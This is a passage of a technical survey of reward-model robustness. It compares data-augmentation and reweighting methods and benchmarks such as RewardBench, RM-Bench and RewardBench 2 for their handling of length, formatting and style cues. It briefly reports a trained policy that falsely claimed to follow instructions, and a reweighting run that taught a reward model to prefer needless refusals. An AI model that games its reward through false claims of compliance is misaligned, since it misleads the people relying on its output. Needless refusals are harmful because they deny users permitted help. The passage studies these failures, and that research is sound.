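The Crome team tested an alternative variant that addresses the objection directly. A language model rewrites the rejected answer, keeping its style but making its content as good as the chosen answer's, and the pair becomes a tie. Suppose a rejected answer about the Moon has section headings and a wrong number, and the chosen one is plain text. Correcting the number but keeping the headings gives two on-topic answers of equal quality. A reward model that still adds 2 points for headings has a loss of 1.13 on this pair, compared with the minimum of 0.69.

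The next table gives the main results for the scoring version of the reward model. The last column shows accuracy on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, which also supplied the training pairs.

| Training data | RewardBench average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 61.5% | 74.6% |
| With RRM's examples | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 65.7% | 74.8% |
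| With Crome's examples | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 69.8% | 74.0% |

Crome's largest advantage is on safety, which fits with the fact that it doesn't label harmful answers as preferred just because they are on topic. It falls behind RRM on Chat Hard, as we would expect if RRM's gain there came from training on off-topic rejected responses. But in the version that takes both responses as input, Crome is slightly ahead on Chat Hard too (72.3% against 71.1%). Its small loss on held-out pairs isn't necessarily a bad sign. If a cue predicts the label in UltraFeedback, a model that stops using it should do a little worse there.

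Adding any kind of tie worked better than using upgraded and degraded answers alone. Ties under unrelated prompts gave the best average on RewardBench, but on-topic ties gave the best result on reWordBench, 12.5% above RRM. On-topic ties should help there because the responses in reWordBench stay on topic. The team still preferred unrelated prompts for their main method because the rewriter didn't always match the content exactly, and correcting the content sometimes changed the style too.

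### Which on-topic ties are worth adding?

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studies on-topic ties for policies trained with DPO. It also explains why a bigger dataset of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. A cue can predict the winner directly, or it can do so because it tends to occur together with real quality. Both relationships are properties of the source of the pairs, so they persist however many pairs a developer collects from it.

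Each of their ties pairs a chosen response with a copy in which only the cue is changed, for example by making the text longer without adding content. Either version is equally likely to be labeled the winner. Suppose the on-topic phrase from before appears in 100 original pairs, always on the winning side. Adding 100 ties that differ only in the phrase lowers its share of wins from 100% to 75%, for a best bonus of log 3, or 1.1 points. With 900 ties, the share is 55% and the bonus is 0.2 points. This time the two-step rule can't avoid the reduction, because both responses in every tie are on topic.

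Nine hundred ties for 100 pairs add a lot of training, so Moya's team select the most useful ones. A tie's effect on the model during training is proportional to $\tanh(|m|/2)$, where $m$ is the margin the current model gives it. A tie with a margin of 2 has almost eight times the effect of one with a margin of 0.2, and a tie with a margin of zero has no effect. They therefore train a model on the original data and keep the ties to which it gives the largest margins, positive or negative. A smaller set of ties chosen this way reduced reliance on the cue about as much as a larger random sample did.

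The theory behind the selection assumes a simplified model and a convenient distribution of ties. It also assumes that the two responses in each tie are equally good. If changing the cue accidentally made the answer worse, a large margin may be correct, and this rule would select the pair even though it isn't a tie.

### Guessing the prompt from the response

Lu and colleagues leave the pairs as they are and add a measure of how well each response reflects its prompt. Their method, CARP, tries to separate what a response owes to the prompt from what it owes to the writer's habits. It works like this:

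1. They collect 20,000 prompts with four responses each. One response comes from an existing dataset and the other three from different language models.
2. They turn each response into a list of active features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state down into many features of which only a few are active at a time.
3. They train a simple linear decoder to predict the prompt's internal representation from the response's features. The four responses to a prompt share its subject but differ in style, so stylistic features should be of little use to the decoder.
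4. The squared error of the prediction becomes a score $s$ for each response. A low error means that the response reveals its prompt well.
5. The reward model trains on the loss $-\log\sigma\big(m + k(s_c - s_r)\big)$, where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the errors for the chosen and rejected responses and $k$ sets the strength of the effect.

If the chosen response reflects the prompt better than the rejected one, the extra term is negative, so the pair looks harder than it is and gets more weight. If the rejected response reflects the prompt better, the pair gets less weight.

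To test the decoder, Lu's team had a model rewrite good responses to be longer or more flattering. The decoder gave the original the lower error in 87.7% of cases. With only one response per prompt in its training data, the figure was 79.3%, and quadrupling the number of prompts raised that only to 83.3%, so variety of style mattered more than the amount of data. However, the decoder's error was no better than chance (48.7%) at distinguishing chosen responses from rejected ones. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the error provides information that the labels don't.

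The 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy over all RewardBench pairs rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. Accuracy rose by 7.0 points on Reasoning and 5.5 on Chat Hard, but fell by 1.5 on Safety. With best-of-8 sampling, the length-adjusted win rate rose only slightly, from 48.3% to 49.9%.

The team also compared scores for a longer and a shorter version of the same answer. The ordinary reward model's choices split about 25 to 75 between them, while the new model's split was nearly even, at 48 to 52. When both versions were long but one went off topic, the ordinary model chose correctly 50.0% of the time and the new model 64.2%. These figures come from only 100 helpfulness prompts.

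The paper's derivation suggests that this method does not remove a cue among on-topic pairs if the cue hardly affects the error. In the ideal case, the new score equals the ordinary score minus $k$ times the error. If the ordinary score includes 2 points for "Sure, here is the response:", and the phrase hardly affects the error, the new score still includes those points. The method can offset a cue such as padding, which makes the prompt harder to recover, but it has no obvious way to offset a short phrase.

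A good refusal may also reflect a harmful prompt less closely than a dangerous answer does, so the error counts against it. Lu's team switch the extra term off in the most extreme 7% of pairs, which only partly solves this. A response can also be wrong even if it reveals its prompt perfectly. For example, the answer that gives 27.3 days for the Moon's phases would have almost the same error as the correct one.

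### Reweighting the pairs already in the dataset

*Patterning in Practice* changes how much each existing training pair counts. The method identifies the pairs that encourage the reward model to use a cue, lowers their weight, and trains the model again.

The RM-Bench test pairs correct and incorrect answers written in plainer and more elaborate styles. The correct answer is more elaborate in Easy comparisons, both answers have the same style in Normal ones, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in Hard ones. A reward model that favors elaborate style therefore does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

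To connect these results with individual training pairs, the researchers sample many slightly different versions of the trained reward model. If the versions with a lower loss on a certain training pair tend to have a higher loss on Hard, giving that pair more weight should make the model worse on Hard. The measure of this is the pair's *susceptibility*:

$$\chi_{ij} = -\,\text{Cov}(\phi_i,\ \ell_j - L),$$

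where $\phi_i$ is the loss on benchmark split $i$, $\ell_j$ the loss on training pair $j$, $L$ the average training loss, and the covariance runs over the sampled versions. A positive value means that more weight on pair $j$ would raise the loss on split $i$.

The researchers then state the change they want, here a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Normal and Hard, and solve for the smallest set of weight changes that should produce it. They swap the chosen and rejected responses in the 5.3% of pairs whose resulting weight is negative.

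They tried this on Gemma 2 9B with 74,508 pairs from the Skywork data, training five times with different random seeds:

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | −14.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | −1.5 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | +14.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | −1.4 |

The model didn't become more accurate overall, but its accuracy depended less on style. A model that ignored style would score the same on all three splits. Here, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. On chat prompts the gap disappeared (65.5% and 65.9%), but both scores were well below the 74.3% for answers in matching styles, so style apparently still swayed individual decisions in both directions. On code the gap hardly changed.

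As a side effect, the method reduced accuracy on Easy comparisons from 96.3% to 52.2% for safety prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse. The researchers traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. The method treated these pairs as rewarding length. It lowered their average weight to 0.27 and swapped the labels on 27% of them, so the model was learning to prefer needless refusals. When the researchers set these weights back to 1 and trained again, the model recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy and kept its gain on Hard.

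This shows that a cue is difficult to remove when good behavior also produces it. A more detailed target, with separate goals for each type of prompt, avoided the collapse, but the gain on Hard was smaller (10.2 points) and the loss on RewardBench 2 was larger (4.3 points).

Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips, but the weights can be reused. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, 13.6 for the 27-billion-parameter version, and only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the goal and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither is an independent test.

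### What has to be known about the cue?

None of these methods gets by on the preference labels alone. Each brings in some outside information about what counts as a cue.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What it treats as a cue |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | Responses to other prompts | Whatever stays with a response when the prompt changes |
| Crome | A language model's list of real qualities | Other differences between answers |
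| Selective ties | A way to change the cue and nothing else | That one cue |
| CARP | Several models' responses to the same prompts | Whatever doesn't help to recover the prompt |
| Reweighting by susceptibilities | A benchmark on which the cue misleads | Whatever the benchmark exposes |

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically when real quality can be separated from a cue. If developers can measure the cue or a stand-in for it, such as length, then under certain conditions they can recover the part of a response's representation that is independent of the cue. Without such a measure, the method relies on differences between annotators. Every annotator has to care about all the real qualities, and no cue may influence every annotator. If every annotator likes long answers, nothing in the labels distinguishes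 length from quality. A dataset labeled by a single judge model is even worse, because it has no disagreement to learn from.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, come closest to using the labels alone. They split the model's representation of a response into two parts and compute the reward from only one. A second predictor is trained to predict the preference from the other part, and training changes the representation until that prediction fails. This is meant to leave length and flattery in the part that the reward doesn't use. But a cue that predicts the labels would help the second predictor, so training favors moving it into the part that the reward does use. Yang's team also limit how much information the part used for the reward can hold, and they report that their reward model reacts less to length and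 flattery. The limit may remove weak cues, but it doesn't favor removing a cue that predicts the label as well as quality does.

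## Do the hardest pairs separate good reward models from weak ones?

Researchers judge methods such as RRM and Crome by how well the reward models they produce score on test pairs. A test pair helps rank two reward models only if one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. If both correctly reject an off-topic answer about sharpening a knife, the gap between their scores doesn't change. It also doesn't change if both are wrong, whether because the pair is too difficult or because it is mislabeled.

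### A test with 400 pairs

Suppose reward models A and B take two tests of 400 pairs each. On the easy test, A gets 98% right and B gets 99%. On the harder one, they get 60% and 75%. All these scores would change a little with a different sample of similar pairs, and the *standard error* is the typical size of such chance variation. For the gap between two accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$ on $n$ pairs, it is

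$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}.$$

| Scores | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 99% | 1 point | 0.9 points | 1.2 |
| 60% and 75% | 15 points | 3.3 points | 4.6 |
| 60% and 61% | 1 point | 3.5 points | 0.3 |

Chance alone rarely produces a gap of more than two standard errors, so only the harder test shows that B is better. The last row shows that a harder test doesn't always help, because chance variation is largest for scores near 50%. It helps only if it widens the gap by a larger factor than it increases the noise.

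The formula treats the two models' results as independent, although both models judge the same pairs. A more exact comparison counts only the pairs they disagree on. On the easy test, B is ahead by four pairs. In the best case for B, those are the only disagreements and B wins all four. Even then, if the two models were equally good, one of them would win all four by chance one time in eight.

### Chat and Chat Hard

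RewardBench, the benchmark that Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, has an easy section and a hard section of chat pairs.

| Section | Pairs | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 290 pairs of a stronger and a weaker model's answers, such as GPT-4 Turbo against the small model Alpaca 7B; 68 pairs of answers with very different ratings, such as 10 and 1 |
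| Chat Hard | 456 | 419 pairs from LLMBar; 37 pairs of answers with similar ratings (7 or 8 against 5 or 6) |

The ten best open models at the time scored between 96.6% and 99.4% on Chat, and between 50.7% and 76.8% on Chat Hard. Models could also rank differently on the two sections. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM got about 2 Chat pairs wrong, compared with 11 for ArmoRM. On Chat Hard, FsfairX got about 159 wrong, compared with 106 for ArmoRM.

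Newer results show the same pattern. Across the 16 models that *RightDiff* compares, Chat scores range from 88.9% to 99.2% and Chat Hard scores from 60.5% to 82.6%. RightDiff's own 8-billion-parameter model has the best Chat Hard score and the second-worst Chat score. The correlation between the two sections' scores across all 16 models is −0.58.

The negative correlation suggests that Chat is not just a less precise measure of the same ability as Chat Hard. The likely reason for it is that some reward models favor polished responses. In Chat, the chosen response usually comes from the stronger model, whereas LLMBar's builders often made the rejected response the more polished one. A reward model that favors polish therefore scores higher on Chat and lower on Chat Hard. SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model in the 2024 results, showed the opposite pattern, with the lowest Chat score of the top 20 and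 the second-highest Chat Hard score.

Low scores don't guarantee a spread between models either. RewardBench also averages results on test sets from older preference datasets, and eight of the ten best models scored between 71.4% and 75.3% on these sets. Lambert and colleagues note that annotator disagreement limits accuracy on such data to 60–70%. Once models reach such a limit, their scores can't reflect further improvement.

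### RM-Bench: the same error in three styles

A low score on Chat Hard could mean that a reward model fails to detect the fault, or that it detects the fault but gives more weight to style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed *RM-Bench* to distinguish these cases. In most pairs, GPT-4o writes both responses, so the chosen response doesn't come from a stronger model.

For chat prompts, the builders had GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had a right and a wrong answer, so those errors occurred naturally. The safety pairs contrast refusing with answering, and an uncensored model wrote the harmful answers. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts.

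One example is a question about Schrödinger's cat. In the correct answer, the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48 points and the wrong one 4.47. When the wrong answer also had a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, it scored 4.66, higher than the correct answer.

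GPT-4o's original answers are detailed and use Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. The builders had it remove the formatting to make a plain version, then summarize that to make a concise one. The three versions of a correct chat answer average 423, 351 and 40 tokens. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, formatted |
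|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right: detailed, formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for being correct and 1.5 points for each step up in style. It wins every Normal comparison by 1 point and loses every Hard one by 0.5 or 2 points. Its Hard score is 0% even though it always gives the correct response the point for correctness. A model that scored only style would also get 0% on Hard, but its Normal score would be at chance, about 50%.

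The table shows four of the 20 models with the best average accuracy in the original results.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The 20 models' Hard scores range from 33.1% to 69.4%, while their Normal scores range only from 64.8% to 74.7%. The hardest comparisons therefore separate the models most, but largely by their style preferences. The last two models in the table are almost equal on Normal and on average, yet 35 points apart on Hard. SOLAR again tends to score elaborate answers lower, which reduces its Easy score as much as it raises its Hard score. The contrast is probably stronger in this group than among reward models in general,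 because a model with a low Hard score needs a high Easy score to reach the top 20.

Normal accuracy better measures whether a reward model detects errors, while Hard accuracy shows whether it still scores the correct response higher when style favors the incorrect one. The leading model did worst in mathematics and code, with Hard accuracies of 28.4% and 30.7%.

More recent averages are higher. In *RightDiff*'s comparison, they range from 52.5% to 76.1%, with the highest from its own 8-billion-parameter model. Code is still difficult, with no model scoring above 66.6%. The comparison leaves out the Skywork-V2 series, which was trained on 26 million curated pairs and, according to *Patterning in Practice*, achieved state-of-the-art robustness to length and formatting on RM-Bench. Ordinary training can still produce style bias, though, as it did in the uncorrected reward model in *Patterning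 in Practice*.

### RewardBench 2: one right answer among four

Malik and colleagues made RewardBench 2 harder partly by comparing one good response with three bad ones in five of its six subsets.

Choosing among four responses instead of two can widen the accuracy gap between reward models, even if the individual responses are no harder to judge. Suppose each model's scores for good and bad responses follow bell curves of the same width. A model that wins 80% of two-way comparisons will then pick the good response out of four 61% of the time, and one that wins 90% will do so 78% of the time. The gap between them grows from 10 percentage points to 17, which with 400 prompts is an increase from 4.0 standard errors to 5.3.

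Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. By this calculation, the format alone would account for about 12 of those points for a model that scored 90% on the original. The material is also new, and about 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions from real users.

The next table covers the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list. The last two columns give the gap between the highest and lowest scores in standard errors, first using each subset's actual number of prompts and then assuming every subset had 160.

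| Subset | Prompts | Lowest | Highest | Gap in standard errors | Gap with 160 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 450 | 88.1% | 96.9% | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Focus | 495 | 80.5% | 98.4% | 9.6 | 5.4 |
| Factuality | 475 | 67.4% | 87.2% | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 61.7% | 89.8% | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 35.0% | 66.3% | 5.9 | 5.9 |

Precise Instruction Following is the hardest subset and has the widest range of scores. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the low scores, because a program checks whether each response obeys a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u". But the subset is small, so it separates the best model from the worst no more clearly than most other subsets. The top two scores, 66.3% and 61.9%, are less than one standard error apart. Per prompt, mathematics and precise instructions separate the models best, and safety separates them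 worst. This supports using hard material as long as there is enough of it.

However, the ranking of models changes from subset to subset. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest score in mathematics and the lowest on Focus, the subset of off-topic answers. A wide spread of scores on one subset may therefore reflect a narrow skill.

The sixth subset, Ties, has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. Suppose it gives "red" 5 points, "green" 3 and "brown" 2.5. The model gets credit for ranking both correct answers above brown, but none for the margins, because the 2-point gap between red and green is larger than the 0.5-point gap between green and brown. A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from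 green to red than from brown to green.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, give more recent results for reward models that write out their reasoning. Here are two of them:

| Test | JudgeLRM-7B | RRM-32B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench Chat | 92.1% | 94.7% | 2.6 points |
| RewardBench Chat Hard | 56.1% | 81.1% | 25.0 points |
| RM-Bench chat prompts | 55.4% | 73.9% | 18.5 points |
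| RewardBench 2 Precise Instruction Following | 9.4% | 34.4% | 25.0 points |
| RewardBench 2 Focus | 29.1% | 83.6% | 54.5 points |

RRM-32B is unrelated to the data-augmentation method RRM. The two models score nearly the same on Chat but differ greatly on every other test in the table. The nine reasoning models that Liu and Wang list score between 9.4% and 36.9% on precise instructions, and five score below the 25% expected from guessing. The format may explain these low scores. A judge built to compare two responses might have to prefer the right one three times in a row, which independent guesses would achieve only 12.5% of the time.

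### Harder questions don't always spread models out

RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench contain many rejected responses that someone requested or constructed. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, avoid these because forced errors may look different from natural ones. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts:

- 16,038 pairs come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models.
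- Other pairs match a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, using questions from five tests with checkable answers.

For the second part, the team sampled 32 answers to each question. They dropped a question if all 32 were right or all were wrong, since it would then make no difference which answer a reward model picked. They also dropped most questions with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers.

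The table below shows the lowest and highest accuracy among nine well-known reward models. The last column shows the accuracy of a baseline that favors the longer answer.

| Pairs | Lowest | Highest | Gap | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes: easy prompts | 56.7% | 66.9% | 10.2 | 59.2% |
| Votes: hard prompts | 56.2% | 66.4% | 10.2 | 59.7% |
| Votes: similar responses | 55.9% | 65.8% | 9.9 | 61.3% |
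| Votes: the shorter response won | 45.8% | 62.7% | 16.9 | 6.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53% | 59% | 6 | 48% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 54% | 64% | 10 | 52% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 63% | 79% | 16 | 50% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 54% | 77% | 23 | 48% |
| MBPP-Plus (programming) | 44% | 74% | 30 | 31% |

Hard prompts separated these models no better than easy ones. A difficult question can still have one clearly better answer, while people may choose by taste between two good answers to an easy one. Pairs with similar responses didn't separate the models any better either.

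GPQA is the clearest case of a test that is too hard. All nine reward models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it shows little about which is best. MMLU-Pro and MATH were easier for most of the models and separated them far better.

In each half of the table, the gap between models is widest on the pairs where the longer answer is usually wrong. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, whose training data includes pairs meant to counter a preference for long answers, scores best on MBPP-Plus. As in RM-Bench, a misleading cue separated the models more than difficult subject matter did. The gap can still be large without such a cue. On MMLU-Pro, length is almost no help in picking the right answer, and the gap is 23 points.

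Reward models that score about the same on one test can also differ widely on another. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists three older reward models that score 60.0%, 60.3% and 60.4% on Frick and colleagues' correctness pairs, but 58.1%, 45.5% and 53.4%, respectively, on RewardBench 2.

### Do higher scores lead to better answers?

The hardest pairs mostly do separate good reward models from weak ones when the models are used for best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from one language model, had each of 113 reward models pick its favorite, and graded the picks on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with its picks' average score across the seven tests.

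The Factuality subset had the strongest correlation, although it is far from the hardest. Malik and colleagues suggest that detecting false statements is useful in many kinds of task. Focus and Ties had weaker correlations, perhaps because none of the seven tests requires those skills directly. The 113 models ranged widely in quality, so the correlations are less useful for choosing between two of the best.

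In reinforcement learning, by contrast, scores on RewardBench 2 made little difference unless the reward model was very weak. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of the same starting policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a comparable policy trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies about as good as the DPO one.

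The match between the reward model and the policy did matter. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. For this reason, some of the highest-scoring models on RewardBench 2 hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues found that scores on other benchmarks were also only weakly linked to PPO results. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

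RM-Bench provides weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between reward models' scores on their benchmark and the performance of policies trained with PPO, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. But they tested only four reward models, and the higher correlation narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). It also doesn't measure the value of the hardest pairs alone, because they used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code. They argued, reasonably, that code answers usually share a style.

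Frick and colleagues tested the nine reward models in the last table by having people judge language models trained with them. Each reward model scored 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The team used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's preferences, then collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena, which converts votes into ratings similar to those used in chess.

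The starting model's rating was 1178. Five of the trained policies finished above it, the best at 1216, and four finished slightly below, though within the margin of error. The policy trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had the lowest rating, 1172, even though this reward model had the best score of the nine on pairs where the shorter response won and the second-best Hard score in RM-Bench's original top 20. Nemotron's policy was still tied for last after the team adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, which suggests that it didn't rank low just because voters preferred the long, formatted answers that other reward models encourage.

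RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with these ratings. The team picked the nine models from the top of that benchmark, where score differences were small and may have reflected little of general value. Agreement with people's votes on Chatbot Arena predicted the ratings best, and overall the new benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77. With only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and Li also helped build the two Athene reward models, which ranked first and second.

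The prediction improved when the team gave more weight to a reward model's worst categories than to its average, with the correlation peaking at 0.80. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one area. Liu and Wang may have seen this in one of their reinforcement learning experiments, where the most accurate pairwise reward model produced a policy whose answers included claims that it had followed the instructions. The policy scored lower than before training on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions.

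## Does training on hard pairs make a better reward model?

Hard test pairs show what a reward model gets wrong, but training it on similar pairs can raise its scores on tests made the same way without helping much on others, as happened with off-topic answers. Tests from a different source, such as people's votes, are therefore better evidence of whether the training helped.

### Six biases in judge models

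OffsetBias was an early test of the idea. Park and colleagues began by collecting mistakes made by six judge models. They guessed which feature had attracted the judges to the wrong response, then tried more examples with that feature. They kept a guess only if most of the models did worse on these examples. Six biases passed:

| Bias | What the judge favors |
|---|---|
| Length | The longer response, whatever its quality |
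| Concreteness | Numbers, cited authorities and technical terms |
| Empty reference | A summary of a text that the user forgot to include, over a request for the text |
| Content continuation | A continuation of the user's text, over the task the user set |
| Nested instruction | An answer to a question inside the user's text, over the main request |
| Familiar knowledge | A well-known fact or idiom, over what the user asked about |

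They then built EvalBiasBench, a test with 80 cases of these biases, and kept a case only when they all agreed on which response was better. Except in the cases that test length bias, neither response is more than twice as long as the other, because larger differences in length seemed to sway judges.

### Making and screening the training pairs

For the training set, the team first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that displayed a particular bias, but GPT-4 struggled to make them difficult enough. Asking for a particular error worked better. GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer that contained a false fact, was incomplete, included irrelevant material, left out something necessary or departed from the instruction. In the prompt's example of a false fact, the kookaburra is described as native to Korea. GPT-4 then checked that each answer was wrong.

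This method produced 5,442 of the 8,504 pairs. The other 3,062 are the off-topic pairs, made by rewriting the prompt.

The last step was *difficulty filtering*, which discards pairs that an existing model already judges correctly. Park and colleagues dropped a pair only if GPT-3.5 and a judge they had trained on 268,000 ordinary preference pairs both got it right. This and the earlier checks removed about 60% of the generated pairs, so the team must have started with roughly 21,000.

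### What the reward model gained and lost

To test the pairs on a reward model, the team started from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM. They trained a second model on OffsetBias and part of FsfairX's original data, then merged the two models' weights. They did this because training FsfairX further on new data alone can make it forget what it learned.

| RewardBench section | FsfairX | With OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
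| Chat | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Chat Hard | 65.1% | 80.7% |
| Safety | 87.8% | 89.0% |
| Reasoning | 86.4% | 90.6% |

The new model got about 71 more pairs right on Chat Hard and 8 fewer on Chat. Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, which uses the same off-topic method as OffsetBias. The gains on Safety and Reasoning are better evidence of a general improvement, although some of them may come from the extra training or the blending. A blend made without OffsetBias would have shown how much of the gains came from those two steps.

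The results on EvalBiasBench are more mixed. Converted from percentages to cases, they are:

| Bias | Cases | FsfairX correct | With OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 17 | 7 | 14 |
| Nested instruction | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| Content continuation | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Concreteness | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Empty reference | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Familiar knowledge | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| All | 80 | 57 | 62 |

The overall score rose from 71.3% to 77.5%, but all of the gain came from the length cases. On the other five biases combined, the model got two fewer cases right. The score on familiar knowledge fell from 91.7% to 58.3%, a difference of four cases. If only those four changed, they would all change in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Park and colleagues take the drop as a sign that their pairs may not cover every bias.

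Training on the same pairs raised their judge model's accuracy from 75.0% to 83.3% on familiar knowledge and from 34.6% to 92.3% on empty references. So these pairs can correct a bias in a judge model without correcting it in a reward model.

### Which pairs did the work?

Park and colleagues also trained the judge without each kind of pair. Their published scores make it possible to work out the results with neither kind, by weighting each subset of a test by its size:

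| Added to the 268,000 ordinary pairs | LLMBar | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.1% | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Off-topic pairs | 77.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |
| Erroneous pairs | 67.2% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| Both | 81.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |

HHH Alignment tests judgments of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The MT-Bench figures combine agreement with people and with GPT-4. Removing the off-topic pairs from the full set lowers only the LLMBar score, while removing the erroneous pairs lowers the score on every test by 3 to 5 points.

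The first row makes the contrast sharper. The erroneous pairs alone raised the scores on HHH Alignment and MT-Bench by about 4 points each but didn't help on LLMBar. The off-topic pairs showed roughly the opposite pattern. There were more erroneous pairs, which may explain part of the difference. They also contained five kinds of error, and Joshi and He found that a wider range of edits helped a model on a different dataset.

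Training pairs made in a similar way to the test pairs don't guarantee a gain, either. LLMBar's GPTOut subset contains wrong answers that GPT-4 wrote on request, much like those in the erroneous pairs. With all of OffsetBias added to the training data, the judge's accuracy on this subset rose only from 59.6% to 60.6%, a gain of one correct verdict out of 94.

### Too much of a counterexample

GPT-4 wrote 88% of the rejected responses in OffsetBias (7,460 of 8,504). Park and colleagues can't tell whether their models learned to find errors or just to penalize GPT-4's habits. They also warn that countering one bias with another may be unstable.

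Their results contain hints of both. The judge lost accuracy on RewardBench's Chat section, as it would if it penalized GPT-4 Turbo's style, because many of the chosen responses there come from that model. But its agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 73.7% to 77.9% after training. MT-Bench includes answers from GPT-4, which presumably won most of their comparisons with weaker models, so a strong penalty on GPT-4's style should have lowered agreement.

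The right number of counterexamples depends on the other data. Suppose GPT-4 wrote exactly one response in each of 10,000 ordinary pairs, and its response was preferred in 70% of them. Adding 4,000 pairs in which its response is rejected would balance the wins and losses. Adding 8,000 instead would lower its win rate to 39% and the best bonus for its style, calculated as for bulleted lists, from 0.85 points to −0.45. OffsetBias made up only about 3% of the judge's training data, which probably limited any overcorrection.

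### Letting a reward model find its own failures

OffsetBias depends on kinds of error that somebody listed in advance. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a reward model's own scores to search for failures that nobody has named. Their method, REFORM, has five steps:

1. Select the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss.
2. For each one, have a policy trained on the preference data write a new good response. At each step, it considers its five most likely next tokens and picks one that lowers the reward, while a second term is meant to keep the text fluent.
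3. Have another policy, trained on the same data with the labels swapped, write a bad response by picking tokens that raise the reward.
4. Keep a good response if it scores below the original rejected one, and a bad response if it scores above the original chosen one.
5. Add the new pairs to the original data and train the reward model again from scratch.

The first step selects the easy pairs that difficulty filtering would discard. These pairs have almost no weight in the loss by the end of training, but Pathmanathan and Huang cite earlier evidence that they strongly influence what a reward model learns. The search then turns each easy pair into hard ones.

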